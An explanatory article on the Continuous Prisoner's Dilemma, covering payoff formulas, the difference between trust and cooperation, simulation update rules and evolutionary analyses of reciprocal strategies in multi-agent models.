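# The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of cooperation in multi-agent simulations

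## From a yes-or-no choice to a level of cooperation

The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each decide how much to help the other. The choice is usually a number from 0, for no help, to 1, for the most help the player can give. Helping lowers the helper's score but raises the partner's by more, so two players who help each other both do well, yet each would do even better by taking the partner's help and giving none. Researchers in biology, economics and computer science use the game in simulations of populations of simple programs, called agents, to study when cooperation spreads and when it collapses. The game grew out of an older one with only two moves and takes most of its vocabulary from it.

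### The binary game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker then supplied the story and the name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers them the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor charge. Staying silent is called cooperation, because it helps the other prisoner, and confessing is called defection.

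Researchers replace the prison sentences with points. Most work uses the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, according to *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents* (2019). The table shows what one player earns.

| Player's own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (the reward) | 0 (the sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (the temptation) | 1 (the punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore the better move whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The values also meet a second condition, that two rewards (6 points) exceed one temptation plus one sucker's payoff (5 points). Otherwise, a pair could earn more by taking turns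 exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a partner's defection in later rounds. The effect of this depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. If two rational players know that it lasts ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because no round follows it. Their choices in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom follow this reasoning all the way back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of fixed length much the same way as open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

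In an open-ended game, each round leads to another with a fixed probability, called the "shadow of the future". A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting once against this strategy gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but a player who then returns to cooperating loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3). The defection therefore raises the player's expected total only if the chance of another round is below two in three. Above that, no strategy scores higher against tit for tat than steady cooperation. Tit for tat also won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in the early 1980s, where it faced a mix of strategies. The second tournament had 63 entrants, all of whom had seen the results of the first.

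Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The best reply to a partner who always defects is still to always defect, so two such players can stay at 1 point each per round for the whole game.

### From a move to a level

Suppose two neighbours have fruit trees, one apples and the other plums, and each picks ten kilos more than their household can eat. In the binary game, each gives the other the whole surplus or none of it. Real neighbours might give four kilos, or six. The cooperation level is the share of the surplus given, so giving six kilos is a level of 0.6. Levels of 0 and 1 correspond to defection and cooperation in the binary game.

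Anything divisible can replace the fruit. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016), agents choose how much effort to spend on a partner, from nothing up to a fixed maximum. Phelps gives the example of animals that groom one another. The groomer gives up foraging time to remove its partner's parasites, and the partner gains some multiple of what the groomer gives up. In one of the test games for learning programs in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), two agents each receive 100 units at every step and divide them between a cooperative contribution and their own store.

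Players are still tempted to give less, because under the usual payoff formulas doing so earns them more in that encounter, whatever the partner gives. But the graded game also allows small changes in cooperation, which the binary game does not. The apple grower can start with one kilo and see what comes back, or take half a kilo off an otherwise generous gift. As Phelps recounts, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt noted that field studies of animals do not always find behaviour like tit for tat. They suspected that the original model failed because it could not represent different degrees of cooperation.

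### Reciprocity, trust and reputation

A helper can receive help in return through direct or indirect reciprocity. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, summarises direct reciprocity as "I help those who helped me" and indirect reciprocity as "I help those who have helped others". The apple grower practises direct reciprocity when she gives to someone because he gave her plums last year, and indirect reciprocity when she gives to a newcomer because the village knows him as generous.

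Direct reciprocity requires an agent to remember only its own encounters, while indirect reciprocity also requires information about other agents' encounters, which can come from observation, gossip or a public score. In a large group, where the same two agents seldom meet again, personal memory is of little use and cooperation has to rely on reputation. This is why *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* treats concern for reputation as a way to sustain cooperation among people who are unlikely to meet again.

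Trust and reputation differ in a similar way. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) defines trust as one agent's subjective expectation about another's future behaviour, based on their past encounters. Trust in this sense is specific to a pair and can differ in each direction, so one neighbour may expect a cooperation level of 0.9 from the other, who expects 0.2 in return. Reputation depends on what other members of the group have seen. Mui and colleagues expect the two to reinforce each other, since a better reputation raises trust, trust makes an agent more likely to reciprocate, and reciprocating improves its reputation.

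The two-agent game in *Coopetition-Gym v1* has a variable named reputation that does not fit the definition above. The program computes it by smoothing one agent's trust in its partner over time, without using any third party's experience, so it is a longer-term measure of trust.

Trust and cooperation are different, so a high cooperation level is not necessarily a sign of trust. When someone in a theatre asks a stranger to watch a coat, the person asking shows trust and the stranger who watches it cooperates. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa et al., 2005) argues that the repeated binary game does not separate trust from cooperation. In that game, a player cannot show trust without cooperating, or show distrust without defecting, and a player who defects out of fear looks exactly like one who defects out of greed.

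Yamagishi and colleagues therefore let each player choose whether to cooperate and also raise or lower how much they had at stake on their partner's behaviour. The researchers used the size of that stake to measure trust. Across six studies, people cooperated at very high rates, about 95% in some cases. They could begin by cooperating with little at stake, and they raised the stake once their partner had reciprocated. The researchers concluded that cooperation leads to trust and not the reverse. Because the game let people limit their risk, the result does not establish which comes first when they cannot, but it does show that people can cooperate well before they trust each other.

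The same gap exists in programs. When its partner always cooperates, tit for tat cooperates in every round but still checks the partner's last move each time. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, argue that equating trust with high cooperation confuses an outcome with one of its causes, and they define trust as reduced checking. Their trusting agent checks its partner every round until cooperative moves outnumber defections by a certain margin, then checks only occasionally. Against a steady cooperator, this agent and tit for tat would leave identical records of full cooperation. So would an agent that always cooperates and has no expectations of anyone. A simulation can support a claim about trust only if it represents trust separately from the cooperation level.

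### What a simulation does

In a multi-agent simulation, agents repeatedly meet, choose their levels of cooperation, collect payoffs and update. Phelps's model draws two agents at random in each period. An agent that spends effort on its partner loses that amount, and the partner gains a multiple of it. After many meetings, strategies with higher total scores become more common in the next generation. The same arithmetic can describe genes that spread through reproduction or habits that spread because people imitate success.

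Imitation needs an exact rule. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy approach destabilizes cooperation in finite populations with clustering coefficient*, used a common one. An agent with total payoff π₁ picks a neighbour at random, looks at the neighbour's total payoff π₂, and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp((π₁ − π₂) / κ)).

The parameter κ sets the amount of noise. If the two payoffs are equal, the probability of copying the neighbour is one half. With κ at 0.1, the value used in these simulations, the probability rises to about 0.73 when the neighbour has earned 0.1 more, and to more than 0.99 when the neighbour has earned 0.5 more. A worse strategy can still spread by luck, particularly in a small population, so Si and colleagues ran each setting up to 100 times, for at least 10,000 steps per run, and averaged over the last 2,000 steps. Perret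 and colleagues also let agents switch occasionally to a strategy that nobody else is using. Otherwise, a population that had converged on one strategy could never leave it.

"Update" can also refer to other processes. In some simulations, an agent never changes its strategy and revises only its opinion of each partner. In others, it learns from its own rewards instead of copying other agents. In every case, a programmer sets the payoffs, the pattern of meetings and the update rule before the first encounter, and the findings are what these produce together. If the program sets each agent's cooperation level equal to its trust, for example, then the fact that cooperation rises with trust is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

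### Three meanings of "60% cooperation"

The main result of a simulation is often a single percentage, but "60% cooperation" can describe three quite different populations. The table compares them, assuming payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and random meetings in a large population.

| What the 60% counts | What the agents do | Points per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 60% of agents always cooperate and 40% always defect | Cooperators average 1.8, defectors 3.4 |
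| Occasions | Every agent cooperates fully 60% of the time and otherwise defects | 0, 1, 3 or 5 by chance, 2.44 on average |
| Amount | Every agent gives 60% of the maximum every time | 2.44 every time |

The last row assumes the interpolated payoff, an average of the binary game's four payoffs weighted by the two players' levels of cooperation. The population average is 2.44 points in every row, so a reader can't tell from the cooperation rate or the average payoff which population a paper describes.

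The populations would still develop differently, because agents imitate those who earn more. Where 40% of agents always defect, the defectors earn nearly twice as much as the cooperators, so copying gradually reduces cooperation. If every agent gives 60% of the maximum, all earn the same, and no agent gains by copying until somebody deviates. Where agents cooperate on 60% of occasions, some will be ahead at any moment through luck alone, and others may copy a strategy that was only lucky.

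Si and colleagues compared these three arrangements, which they call discrete, mixed and continuous strategies. Their continuous strategy is formally a probability, but it works as an amount in the calculation because the agent receives the expected payoff rather than the payoff of a single draw. When any two agents could meet and the population was small, the final cooperation rate varied most from run to run with mixed strategies, less with continuous ones and least with discrete ones. The choice mattered less with 10,000 agents, where the three averages nearly coincided except in the limiting case where cooperating and defecting give the same payoff.

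The difference between a level of cooperation and a probability of cooperating also affects what a partner can learn. A player can see in one encounter that a neighbour gave 0.6, but needs many encounters to tell a neighbour who cooperates 60% of the time from one who cooperates half the time. A paper's notation may not show which is meant. In Sorrentino and Mecholsky's *Stability of strategies in payoff-driven evolutionary games on networks*, players can pick any strategy between 0 and 1, as in the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, but an intermediate number is the probability of cooperating over many interactions.

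### Graded choice and continuous time

The word "continuous" also causes confusion. In the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, it means that players can choose any level of cooperation within a range. Some researchers use the same name for a game that has only two moves but runs in continuous time, so players can switch moves at any moment. Laboratory experiments with people have also used this design. It is suited to studying how the speed of retaliation affects cooperation, but not how much each player gives.

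*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) calls its game a Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players can only cooperate or defect. Two agents, each run by a large language model, make this choice once a second for a minute. Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell when each move took 5 or 10 seconds to reach the other agent, and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds.

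## The payoff formulas and what follows from them alone

The binary game's payoff table covers four situations. When two players can each choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 1, a simulation needs a formula that scores every combination of levels. Researchers use several such formulas, which differ in how much partial cooperation is worth. With some of them, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma over only part of the range of levels.

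### The interpolated payoff

Simulation papers such as *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents* take their formula from Verhoeff's *The Trader's Dilemma* (1992). Verhoeff imagined two traders who exchange boxes, one of rice and one of beans. In the binary game, each trader brings a full box or an empty one. Verhoeff also allowed partly filled boxes, since a trader may hope the other won't notice a few missing beans. Eindhoven University of Technology published the work in 1993 as *A continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma*, and a 1998 revision added the traders to the title.

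Suppose a player fills the box to level a and the partner fills the other box to level b. The formula treats the exchange as a blend of the four outcomes of the binary game. The reward of 3 has the weight ab, the sucker's payoff of 0 has a(1 − b), the temptation of 5 has (1 − a)b, and the punishment of 1 has (1 − a)(1 − b). These weights always add up to 1. The player's payoff is

p(a, b) = 3ab + 0 × a(1 − b) + 5(1 − a)b + 1 × (1 − a)(1 − b),

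which simplifies to

p(a, b) = 1 − a + 4b − ab.

The table shows some results.

| Player's level | Partner's level | Player's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

If the partner's level b stays the same, raising a lowers the player's payoff by 1 + b points per unit. The term −a accounts for 1 point and −ab for the other b. Bringing an extra tenth of a box loses the player 0.1 points against a partner who brings nothing and 0.2 against a partner who brings a full box. Raising a always lowers the payoff, so the best single reply to any b is a = 0.

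Each unit a player gives adds between 3 and 4 points to the partner's payoff and takes only 1 to 2 from the player's own, depending on how much the partner gives. When both choose the same level a, each earns 1 + 3a − a², which rises throughout, from 1 point at level 0 to 3 points at level 1. Moving from level 0 to 0.5 adds 1.25 points, and moving from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.75.

When the levels differ, the player who gives less always scores higher. Verhoeff showed that the gap in scores equals the difference in levels times the difference between the temptation and the sucker's payoff, which is 5 here. In the last row of the table, the levels are 0.5 apart and the scores are 2.5 apart.

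Verhoeff also used the row with two half-filled boxes to show that some strategies are harder to define in a graded game. A strategy called Pavlov repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one. In the binary game, it has only one other move to change to. In the graded game, a trader who earned 2.25 points when 3 were possible could bring more next time to encourage the partner or less to punish the partner, and Pavlov's rule does not determine which.

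Nakamura (2026), in *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games*, points out that only one formula matches the binary game at its four corners and is linear in each player's cooperation level when the other's is fixed. Verhoeff chose this formula from infinitely many for its simplicity. It may not suit every exchange. To a hungry household, for example, half a box of rice may be worth much more than half the value of a full box.

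### Where the dilemma can fail

One way to test a graded game is to restrict players to two levels and check whether the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the formula above, it is for every pair of levels. With 0.3 and 0.7, for example, a player at 0.3 facing 0.7 earns 3.29 points, two players at 0.7 earn 2.61 each, two at 0.3 earn 1.81 each, and a player at 0.7 facing 0.3 earns 1.29. These payoffs have the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players who take turns exploiting each other still earn less on average than they would if both stayed at 0.7.

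It does not hold for every set of payoffs that makes the binary game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Verhoeff gives an example in which the punishment is 2.75 and the other payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 0. Giving less still earns a player more points whatever the partner does, and full cooperation is still the best outcome the pair can share. But if both players choose a level of one third, they earn 2.67 points each, less than the 2.75 they would get by giving nothing. If they started at 0 and raised their levels together, both would lose points at first, and they would be better off than at the start only after passing two thirds. With payoffs like these, the small steps that a graded game allows do not help cooperation get started.

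### The linear cost-benefit payoff

Many biologists use a simpler formula. A player at level x facing a partner at level y earns

By − Cx,

where B is the benefit of a full unit of help and C is its cost. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026), individuals play this game within groups, and whole groups play it against neighbouring groups. The only part of the payoff under a player's own control is −Cx, so a player can raise it only by giving less.

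Two players at the same level x each earn (B − C)x. If B is greater than C, both gain by raising x together. If B is smaller than C, help takes more from the giver than it adds for the receiver. Giving nothing is still the best reply, but it is also best for the pair, so there is no dilemma.

With B = 3 and C = 1, the four corner payoffs of the linear game are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Cooperating by an extra tenth of a unit lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 points against any partner. Under the interpolated payoff, the same increase lowers it twice as much against a full cooperator as against a defector. No choice of B and C can reproduce the gaps between 5, 3, 1 and 0, because in the linear game the temptation and sucker's payoffs have the same sum as the reward and punishment payoffs, whereas 5 + 0 is 5 and 3 + 1 is 4. When the two sums are equal, the ab term disappears and the interpolated payoff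 becomes the linear one plus a constant.

### Curved costs and benefits

Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton introduced a more general form in 1999. A player makes an investment I, which can be any amount from 0 upwards. This lowers the player's payoff by C(I) and raises the partner's by B(I), and either function can be a curve. A player who invests x and whose partner invests y earns B(y) − C(x).

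*Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, uses the benefit 8(1 − e⁻ᴵ) and the cost 0.7I for an investment I. The first unit of investment is worth 5.06 points to the partner, the second adds 1.86, and the third adds 0.68, slightly less than the 0.7 it costs. Two players who invest equally do best at about 2.4 units each, where each earns about 5.6 points. Beyond about 11.4 units each, the cost exceeds the benefit, and both would be better off investing nothing.

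Two conditions make this game a Prisoner's Dilemma between investing nothing and investing some amount I. The cost must rise with the investment, so that 0 is the best reply, and B(I) must be greater than C(I), so that both players do better when both invest I than when neither invests. In the example above, both conditions hold up to 11.4 units. But two players who each invest 5 units would both gain by cutting back to 2.4, so between those two levels, investing less is better for each player and for the pair.

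The dilemma also may not arise if givers benefit from their own help. In the continuous snowdrift game, the payoff is B(x + y) − C(x), so the benefit depends on what both players invest. The name comes from two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, who both get through if either one clears it. Hauert notes in *Class CSD*, a documentation page for simulation software, that when the partner invests nothing, investing a little is better than investing nothing. Under some benefit and cost curves, a population can split into high and low investors.

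Researchers have disagreed about how to distinguish the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma from the continuous snowdrift game. In *Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games*, Shutters (2013) argued that others had misclassified games when extending them from two moves to a range, and classified games by the payoffs at full cooperation and full defection. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback replied with a counterexample in *A comment on "Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games"* (2013). They used the snowdrift formula with a benefit of z² + 2z and a cost of 5x² + x, where z is the total investment and x is the player's own. When each player invests either 0 or 1, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −3, which make a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if a player's partner invests nothing, the player earns 0.06 by investing 0.1 and 0 by investing nothing. In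 an evolving population, investment settles at one sixth rather than zero.

The example shows that the payoffs for full cooperation and full defection are not enough to predict what happens at intermediate levels. In a population where levels change by small steps, agents at 0.10 compete with agents at 0.11, and full cooperators may never meet full defectors. Doebeli and colleagues therefore reserve the name Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma for games in which players get none of the benefit they create. They regard the choice of name as semantic, and it does not affect the calculation.

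### A level compared with a probability

The weights in the interpolated payoff have a second meaning. If one player cooperates fully with probability a and the partner does so independently with probability b, the chance that both cooperate is ab, the chance that only the partner does is (1 − a)b, and so on. The expected payoff in the binary game is therefore the same formula. This explains why full cooperation on 60% of occasions and a steady level of 0.6 both averaged 2.44 points in the earlier comparison. The first average is

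0.36 × 3 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.16 × 1 = 2.44,

and the second is 1 + 1.8 − 0.36 = 2.44.

This works only if the two players choose independently. If both cooperated on the same 60% of occasions, they would average only 2.2 points. Dependence can also raise the average. When one of two tit-for-tat players starts by defecting, they take turns exploiting each other, so each cooperates half the time and averages 2.5 points, whereas two players who always give 0.5 earn 2.25 each. In repeated play, moves depend on earlier moves, so a frequency of cooperation can't simply be treated as a level of cooperation.

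A partner can also see a level in one encounter but needs many to estimate a probability. For a probability of 0.6, the estimate is typically still about 5 percentage points off after 100 encounters. Verhoeff describes a strategy, invented by Renze de Waal, that uses this difference. It opens with a secret level, such as 0.93. If the partner opens with the same level, it cooperates and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it defects for the rest of the game. Agents using this strategy recognise one another after one exchange, which they couldn't do if they had only two moves to choose from.

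*Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (Ueda and Fujita, 2025) treats each player as a population whose mix of moves is visible, so players can see each other's probabilities directly. Some strategies in repeated games can fix the partner's long-run average payoff, whatever the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with probability 2/3 leaves the partner with at least 2 points per round, and one who cooperates with probability 1/4 leaves the partner with at most 2. By switching between these probabilities depending on what happened in the last round, the player can hold the partner's average at exactly 2.

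In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can do the same by switching between full cooperation and full defection, so visible mixtures add no new targets. Ueda and Fujita also constructed a three-move game in which a player could fix the partner's average payoff at 0 with visible mixtures but not with the original moves. Making levels observable can therefore change what a player can achieve, even when the average payoffs are the same.

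### How curvature breaks the equivalence

Helping at level x and helping fully with probability x no longer earn the same on average when payoffs are nonlinear in x. Suppose help at level x gives the partner 4√x points and takes 2x points from the giver. Two players who both help fully earn 4 − 2 = 2 points each, the most that two players at the same level can get. If both help at level 0.5, each receives 2.83 points, about 71% of the full benefit, and loses 1, half as much as before, for a total of 1.83.

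If each player instead gives everything on a random half of occasions and nothing on the rest, the payoffs of 2, −2, 4 and 0 are equally likely and average 1. The steady pair gives the same amount in the long run but earns nearly twice as much. Even two players who always give a quarter do better than the random pair, earning 1.5 points each.

Benefits can also accelerate as investment increases. For example, half a bridge is worth less than half as much as a whole one. In the table, the cost stays at 2x and only the shape of the benefit changes.

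| Benefit to the partner | Both always give 0.5 | Both give everything half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4√x | 1.83 | 1 |
| 4x | 1 | 1 |
| 4x² | 0 | 1 |

All three games have the same corner payoffs, with 2 points each for two full cooperators, and in all three the best reply is to give nothing. But steady, moderate help is nearly as good as full cooperation in the first game and worthless in the last. *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups* reports that populations on networks reached different equilibria depending on whether agents' choices were binary, graded or mixed.

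### What the formulas settle before a simulation runs

Suppose agents have fixed levels of cooperation, meet at random in a large population and never respond to one another. If the average level is m, an agent at level a earns 1 + 4m − a(1 + m) on average under the interpolated payoff. Agents with lower levels therefore earn more at every value of m, and cooperation will decline if agents copy those who earn more. This decline follows from the payoff formula, so a simulation that reproduces it only confirms the arithmetic. The same is true of the linear payoff, and of curved payoffs when costs rise with the level and givers get none of the benefit from their own giving.

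Under the interpolated payoff, the population's average payoff is also fixed at 1 + 3m − m², where m is the average level of cooperation. This rises with m, so if a study of random meetings reports that cooperation and average payoffs rose together, the second result follows from the first.

Agents benefit from giving more only if they also receive more, and the formula shows how much more. If each unit a player adds comes with k extra units from the partner, the player loses 1 + b points and gains (4 − a)k. Between two players near level 0, giving more is beneficial if k is above one quarter. Near full cooperation, k has to be above two thirds, so under these payoffs starting cooperation takes a weaker response than maintaining it. Under the linear payoff, the threshold is C/B at every level.

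Verhoeff's damped tit for tat shows how this applies to repeated play. It starts with full cooperation and matches only part of any shortfall in its partner's cooperation. If it matches three quarters, a partner who drops from 1 to 0.6 gets 0.7 in the next round, instead of the 0.6 that ordinary tit for tat would give. Verhoeff proved that no strategy does better against it than steady cooperation if the share it matches, multiplied by the chance of another round, is at least two thirds. For a share of three quarters, this requires at least an eight in nine chance of another round. Punishment can therefore be milder than the offence if the players are likely enough to meet again. The formulas do not determine whether agents will come to respond this strongly when they evolve, learn or rely on reputation.

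## Mathematical analysis of repeated play and selection

Theorists use invasion analysis to find out whether agents will come to reciprocate. They suppose that a few agents in a population start using a different strategy, which spreads if those agents score higher than the rest. This lets theorists compare a few payoffs instead of simulating thousands of encounters.

### Testing whether a strategy can invade

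Theorists call the strategy that nearly everyone uses the resident and the new one the mutant. While mutants are rare, almost all encounters are with residents, so a mutant can invade if it earns more against a resident than residents earn against each other, and it dies out if it earns less. If the two payoffs are equal, the payoffs from the rare encounters with mutants determine whether the mutant spreads. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can invade a population that uses it.

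The payoff formulas imply that cooperation declines when agents never respond to one another, and invasion analysis shows how. Suppose the agents in a large well-mixed population all give 0.50, never meet the same partner twice, and have a linear payoff with B = 3 and C = 1. Each earns 1 point per encounter. A mutant who gives 0.49 still receives 1.50 points from its partner but gives up only 0.49, so it earns 1.01. A mutant who gives 0.51 earns 0.99. The less generous mutant therefore spreads. Mutants and residents meet the same mix of partners, so the mutants stay 0.01 points ahead until they have replaced the residents.

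Everyone then gives 0.49 and earns 0.98, which is less than before, and a mutant who gives 0.48 can invade in turn. This repeats until everyone gives 0. At that point, a mutant who gives 0.01 lowers its own payoff and gets nothing in return.

Repetition can stop this decline if partners respond strongly enough to smaller gifts, but the responses evolve too.

### Linear reactive strategies

Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, a pair of papers, studied a simple family of responses. A linear reactive strategy has an opening level and a rule for every later round:

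next level = slope × partner's last level + constant.

Tit for tat has a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. Suppose instead that two players use a slope of 0.9 and a constant of 0.1, and that both are giving 1 when one of them slips to 0.5. The partner responds with 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The first player responds with 0.595, and the next response is about 0.64. Each response closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full cooperation, so the pair gradually returns towards it. Two tit-for-tat players would keep answering 0.5 with 0.5 for the rest of the game.

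Without the added 0.1, cooperation decays even if neither player makes a mistake. Two players who start at 1 give 0.9 in the next round, then 0.81, and are below 0.1 after 22 rounds.

In the second paper, Wahl and Nowak added errors and found that cooperative strategies able to resist defectors were optimistic, generous and uncompromising. Optimistic strategies open with a high level of cooperation, generous ones always offer more than the partner just gave, and uncompromising ones cooperate fully only with a partner who has fully cooperated. The rule with a slope of 0.9 and a constant of 0.1 is generous and uncompromising, and it is also optimistic if it opens near 1.

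Errors must also be rare enough for cooperation to emerge. Wahl and Nowak showed that B(1 − p) must be greater than C, where p is the error rate, though meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. With B = 3 and C = 1, the error rate has to be below two thirds, and with B = 1.2 and the same C, below one sixth.

In this model, more cooperative strategies invaded even those that kept defectors out, and later gave way to defectors. For example, suppose that B = 3 and C = 1, and that in a long game each player slips once from 1 to 0.5, at different times. When both players have a slope of 0.9, they recover slowly, and each loses 10 points in total from the two slips. A more forgiving mutant, with a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, recovers faster when paired with one of them and loses only 3.8 points, so it can invade.

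A still more forgiving strategy, with a slope of 0.3 and a constant of 0.7, can invade next. But a partner who stops giving to this strategy saves 1 point per round and loses only 0.9 points' worth of help, so defectors can now spread. Wahl and Nowak concluded that in the long run the population either cycles endlessly or settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

### The case for exact copying

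André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, asked whether any response rule could resist every mutant. They considered games long enough for two players to settle on steady levels of cooperation, and ignored the rounds before that. They could then describe a strategy by two numbers, the level at which two of its users settle and the slope of their responses near that level.

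The slope measures how much extra help a player gets back for giving slightly more. A strategy can be stable only if the slope times the benefit of receiving an extra unit equals the payoff lost by giving one, so that a player gains nothing by giving slightly more or less.

This condition leaves infinitely many candidates. André and Day's simulations used a benefit of 2u and a cost of u² for a level u, so the condition holds whenever the slope equals the level. Players who ignore each other and give nothing meet it and earn 0. Players with a slope of 0.5 who settle at a level of 0.5 also meet it and earn 0.75 each, as do players with a slope of 1 who settle at a level of 1 and earn 1 each.

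André and Day narrowed the set of candidate strategies by including the rare encounters between two mutants. In a population with a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25, for example, cooperation settles at 0.5. A mutant has a slope of 0.8 and a constant of 0.106. The table shows what each earns once the players have settled.

| Player | Against a resident | Against a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.7500 | 0.7650 |
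| Mutant | 0.7499 | 0.7791 |

The mutant scores 0.0001 points less than a resident does against residents, but 0.0141 points more against mutants, because two mutants settle at 0.53 and share the gain. It therefore outscores the residents once mutants make up about 0.7% of the population. If the mutant's level differs from the residents' by only a tenth as much, this threshold falls to about 0.07%. However small the mutants' share, a mutant whose level is close enough to the residents' outscores them.

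The only exception is a slope of exactly 1 at the level that is best for the pair. André and Day reached the same result for finite populations of any size. The simplest such strategy, which they call the mirror rule, opens at the best level and then copies the partner. Against any other strategy, it ends up at the partner's level and earns the same payoff. Two players using the mirror rule earn the most that two players at equal levels can. Therefore, no strategy can outscore it at any frequency.

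This result seems to conflict with Wahl and Nowak's simulations, which did not settle on perfect copying. André and Day attribute the difference to mutation. If mutant slopes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of a slope of exactly 1 is practically zero, and strategies close to it can evolve in either direction. In their main simulations, André and Day set 1% of mutations to produce exact copying, and it took over once it appeared. They argue that copying is biologically simple and so should arise more often in nature than it would by random draw. The argument is plausible, but their simulations assumed this higher frequency and did not test it.

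Errors are a more serious problem. The mirror rule does not restore the level after a slip, so repeated errors make it drift. André and Day found that players can slow the drift by moving only partway towards their partner's level. Suppose two players are at level 1, and one appears to give 0.5 by mistake but knows that they meant to give 1. If both copy exactly, their average level from then on is 0.75. If each closes only a fifth of the gap per round, it is 0.95. Moving partway also delays the response to a real defector. To stop the drift, a strategy has to give more than a partner whose level is too low, and defectors can exploit that. André and Day could not predict how strategies would evolve in that case.

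### The dispute over raising the stakes

None of these strategies specifies how two strangers should begin. A player who invests heavily in the first round risks a large loss to a defector. In 1998, Roberts and Sherratt proposed a strategy called "raise the stakes", in which a player starts with a small investment and increases it in steps as long as the partner matches or betters it. This limits the loss to a defector and still lets two cooperative players reach a high level of investment.

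Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied in 1999 that the strategy evolves into defection. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, trace the disagreement to the size of the steps. Raising the stakes succeeds when investments come in fixed units, because a rival strategy has to differ by at least a whole unit, but it fails when investments vary continuously. A rival can then open at 0.099 when everyone else opens at 0.100, or increase its investment by slightly less each time. Such a rival gives almost the same amounts, but play can go very differently because the rival has not matched a partner who opened at 0.100.

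The reply concerns what happens to the strategy over many generations of small mutations. It does not show that starting small is a bad idea for an individual with a new partner, and people in the experiment reported in *The development of cooperative relationships* increased their donations over successive rounds.

### Responding to one's own payoff

In 2002, Killingback and Doebeli proposed an alternative model in which a player's next investment is a constant plus β times the player's own last payoff. Players invest more after a higher payoff, and they don't need to know how much their partner invested.

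This produces reciprocity indirectly. If one player gives an extra unit, the partner's payoff rises by B, and the partner then gives more. The partner's own extra giving costs C per unit, which holds the response back. Once the levels settle, each extra unit brings βB / (1 + βC) units in return. Extra giving pays if this return, multiplied by B, exceeds C, which requires

β > C / (B² − C²).

With C = 1, β must be above 0.125 when B = 3 and above about 4.8 when B = 1.1. Cooperation therefore needs a much stronger response when the benefit of help is only slightly greater than its cost. For curved payoffs, B and C are the benefit and cost of the first small unit of help. Above the threshold, Killingback and Doebeli expected some cooperation to evolve from a population that gives nothing.

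André and Day derived the same threshold but found that no single strategy of this type can resist every mutant. At the level that is best for the pair, a stable strategy would have to match small changes exactly. But an extra unit from both players there adds as much to the benefit as to the cost. Their payoffs hardly change, so players who respond only to their payoffs barely react.

Simulations by Killingback and Doebeli suggested that a stable mixture of strategies could persist. André and Day accept that possibility but note that a population changing very slowly would look much the same. The threshold is therefore a more reliable predictor of when cooperation can start than of where it will end up.

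### A cooperative equilibrium that stays open to invaders

Le and Boyd (2007), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reached a conclusion less favourable to cooperation than André and Day did in the same year. In their model, with a limited set of strategies, a generous strategy earned the highest possible payoff against itself. It was stable near the cooperative equilibrium, but uncooperative strategies could always invade at the equilibrium itself and eventually destabilise it.

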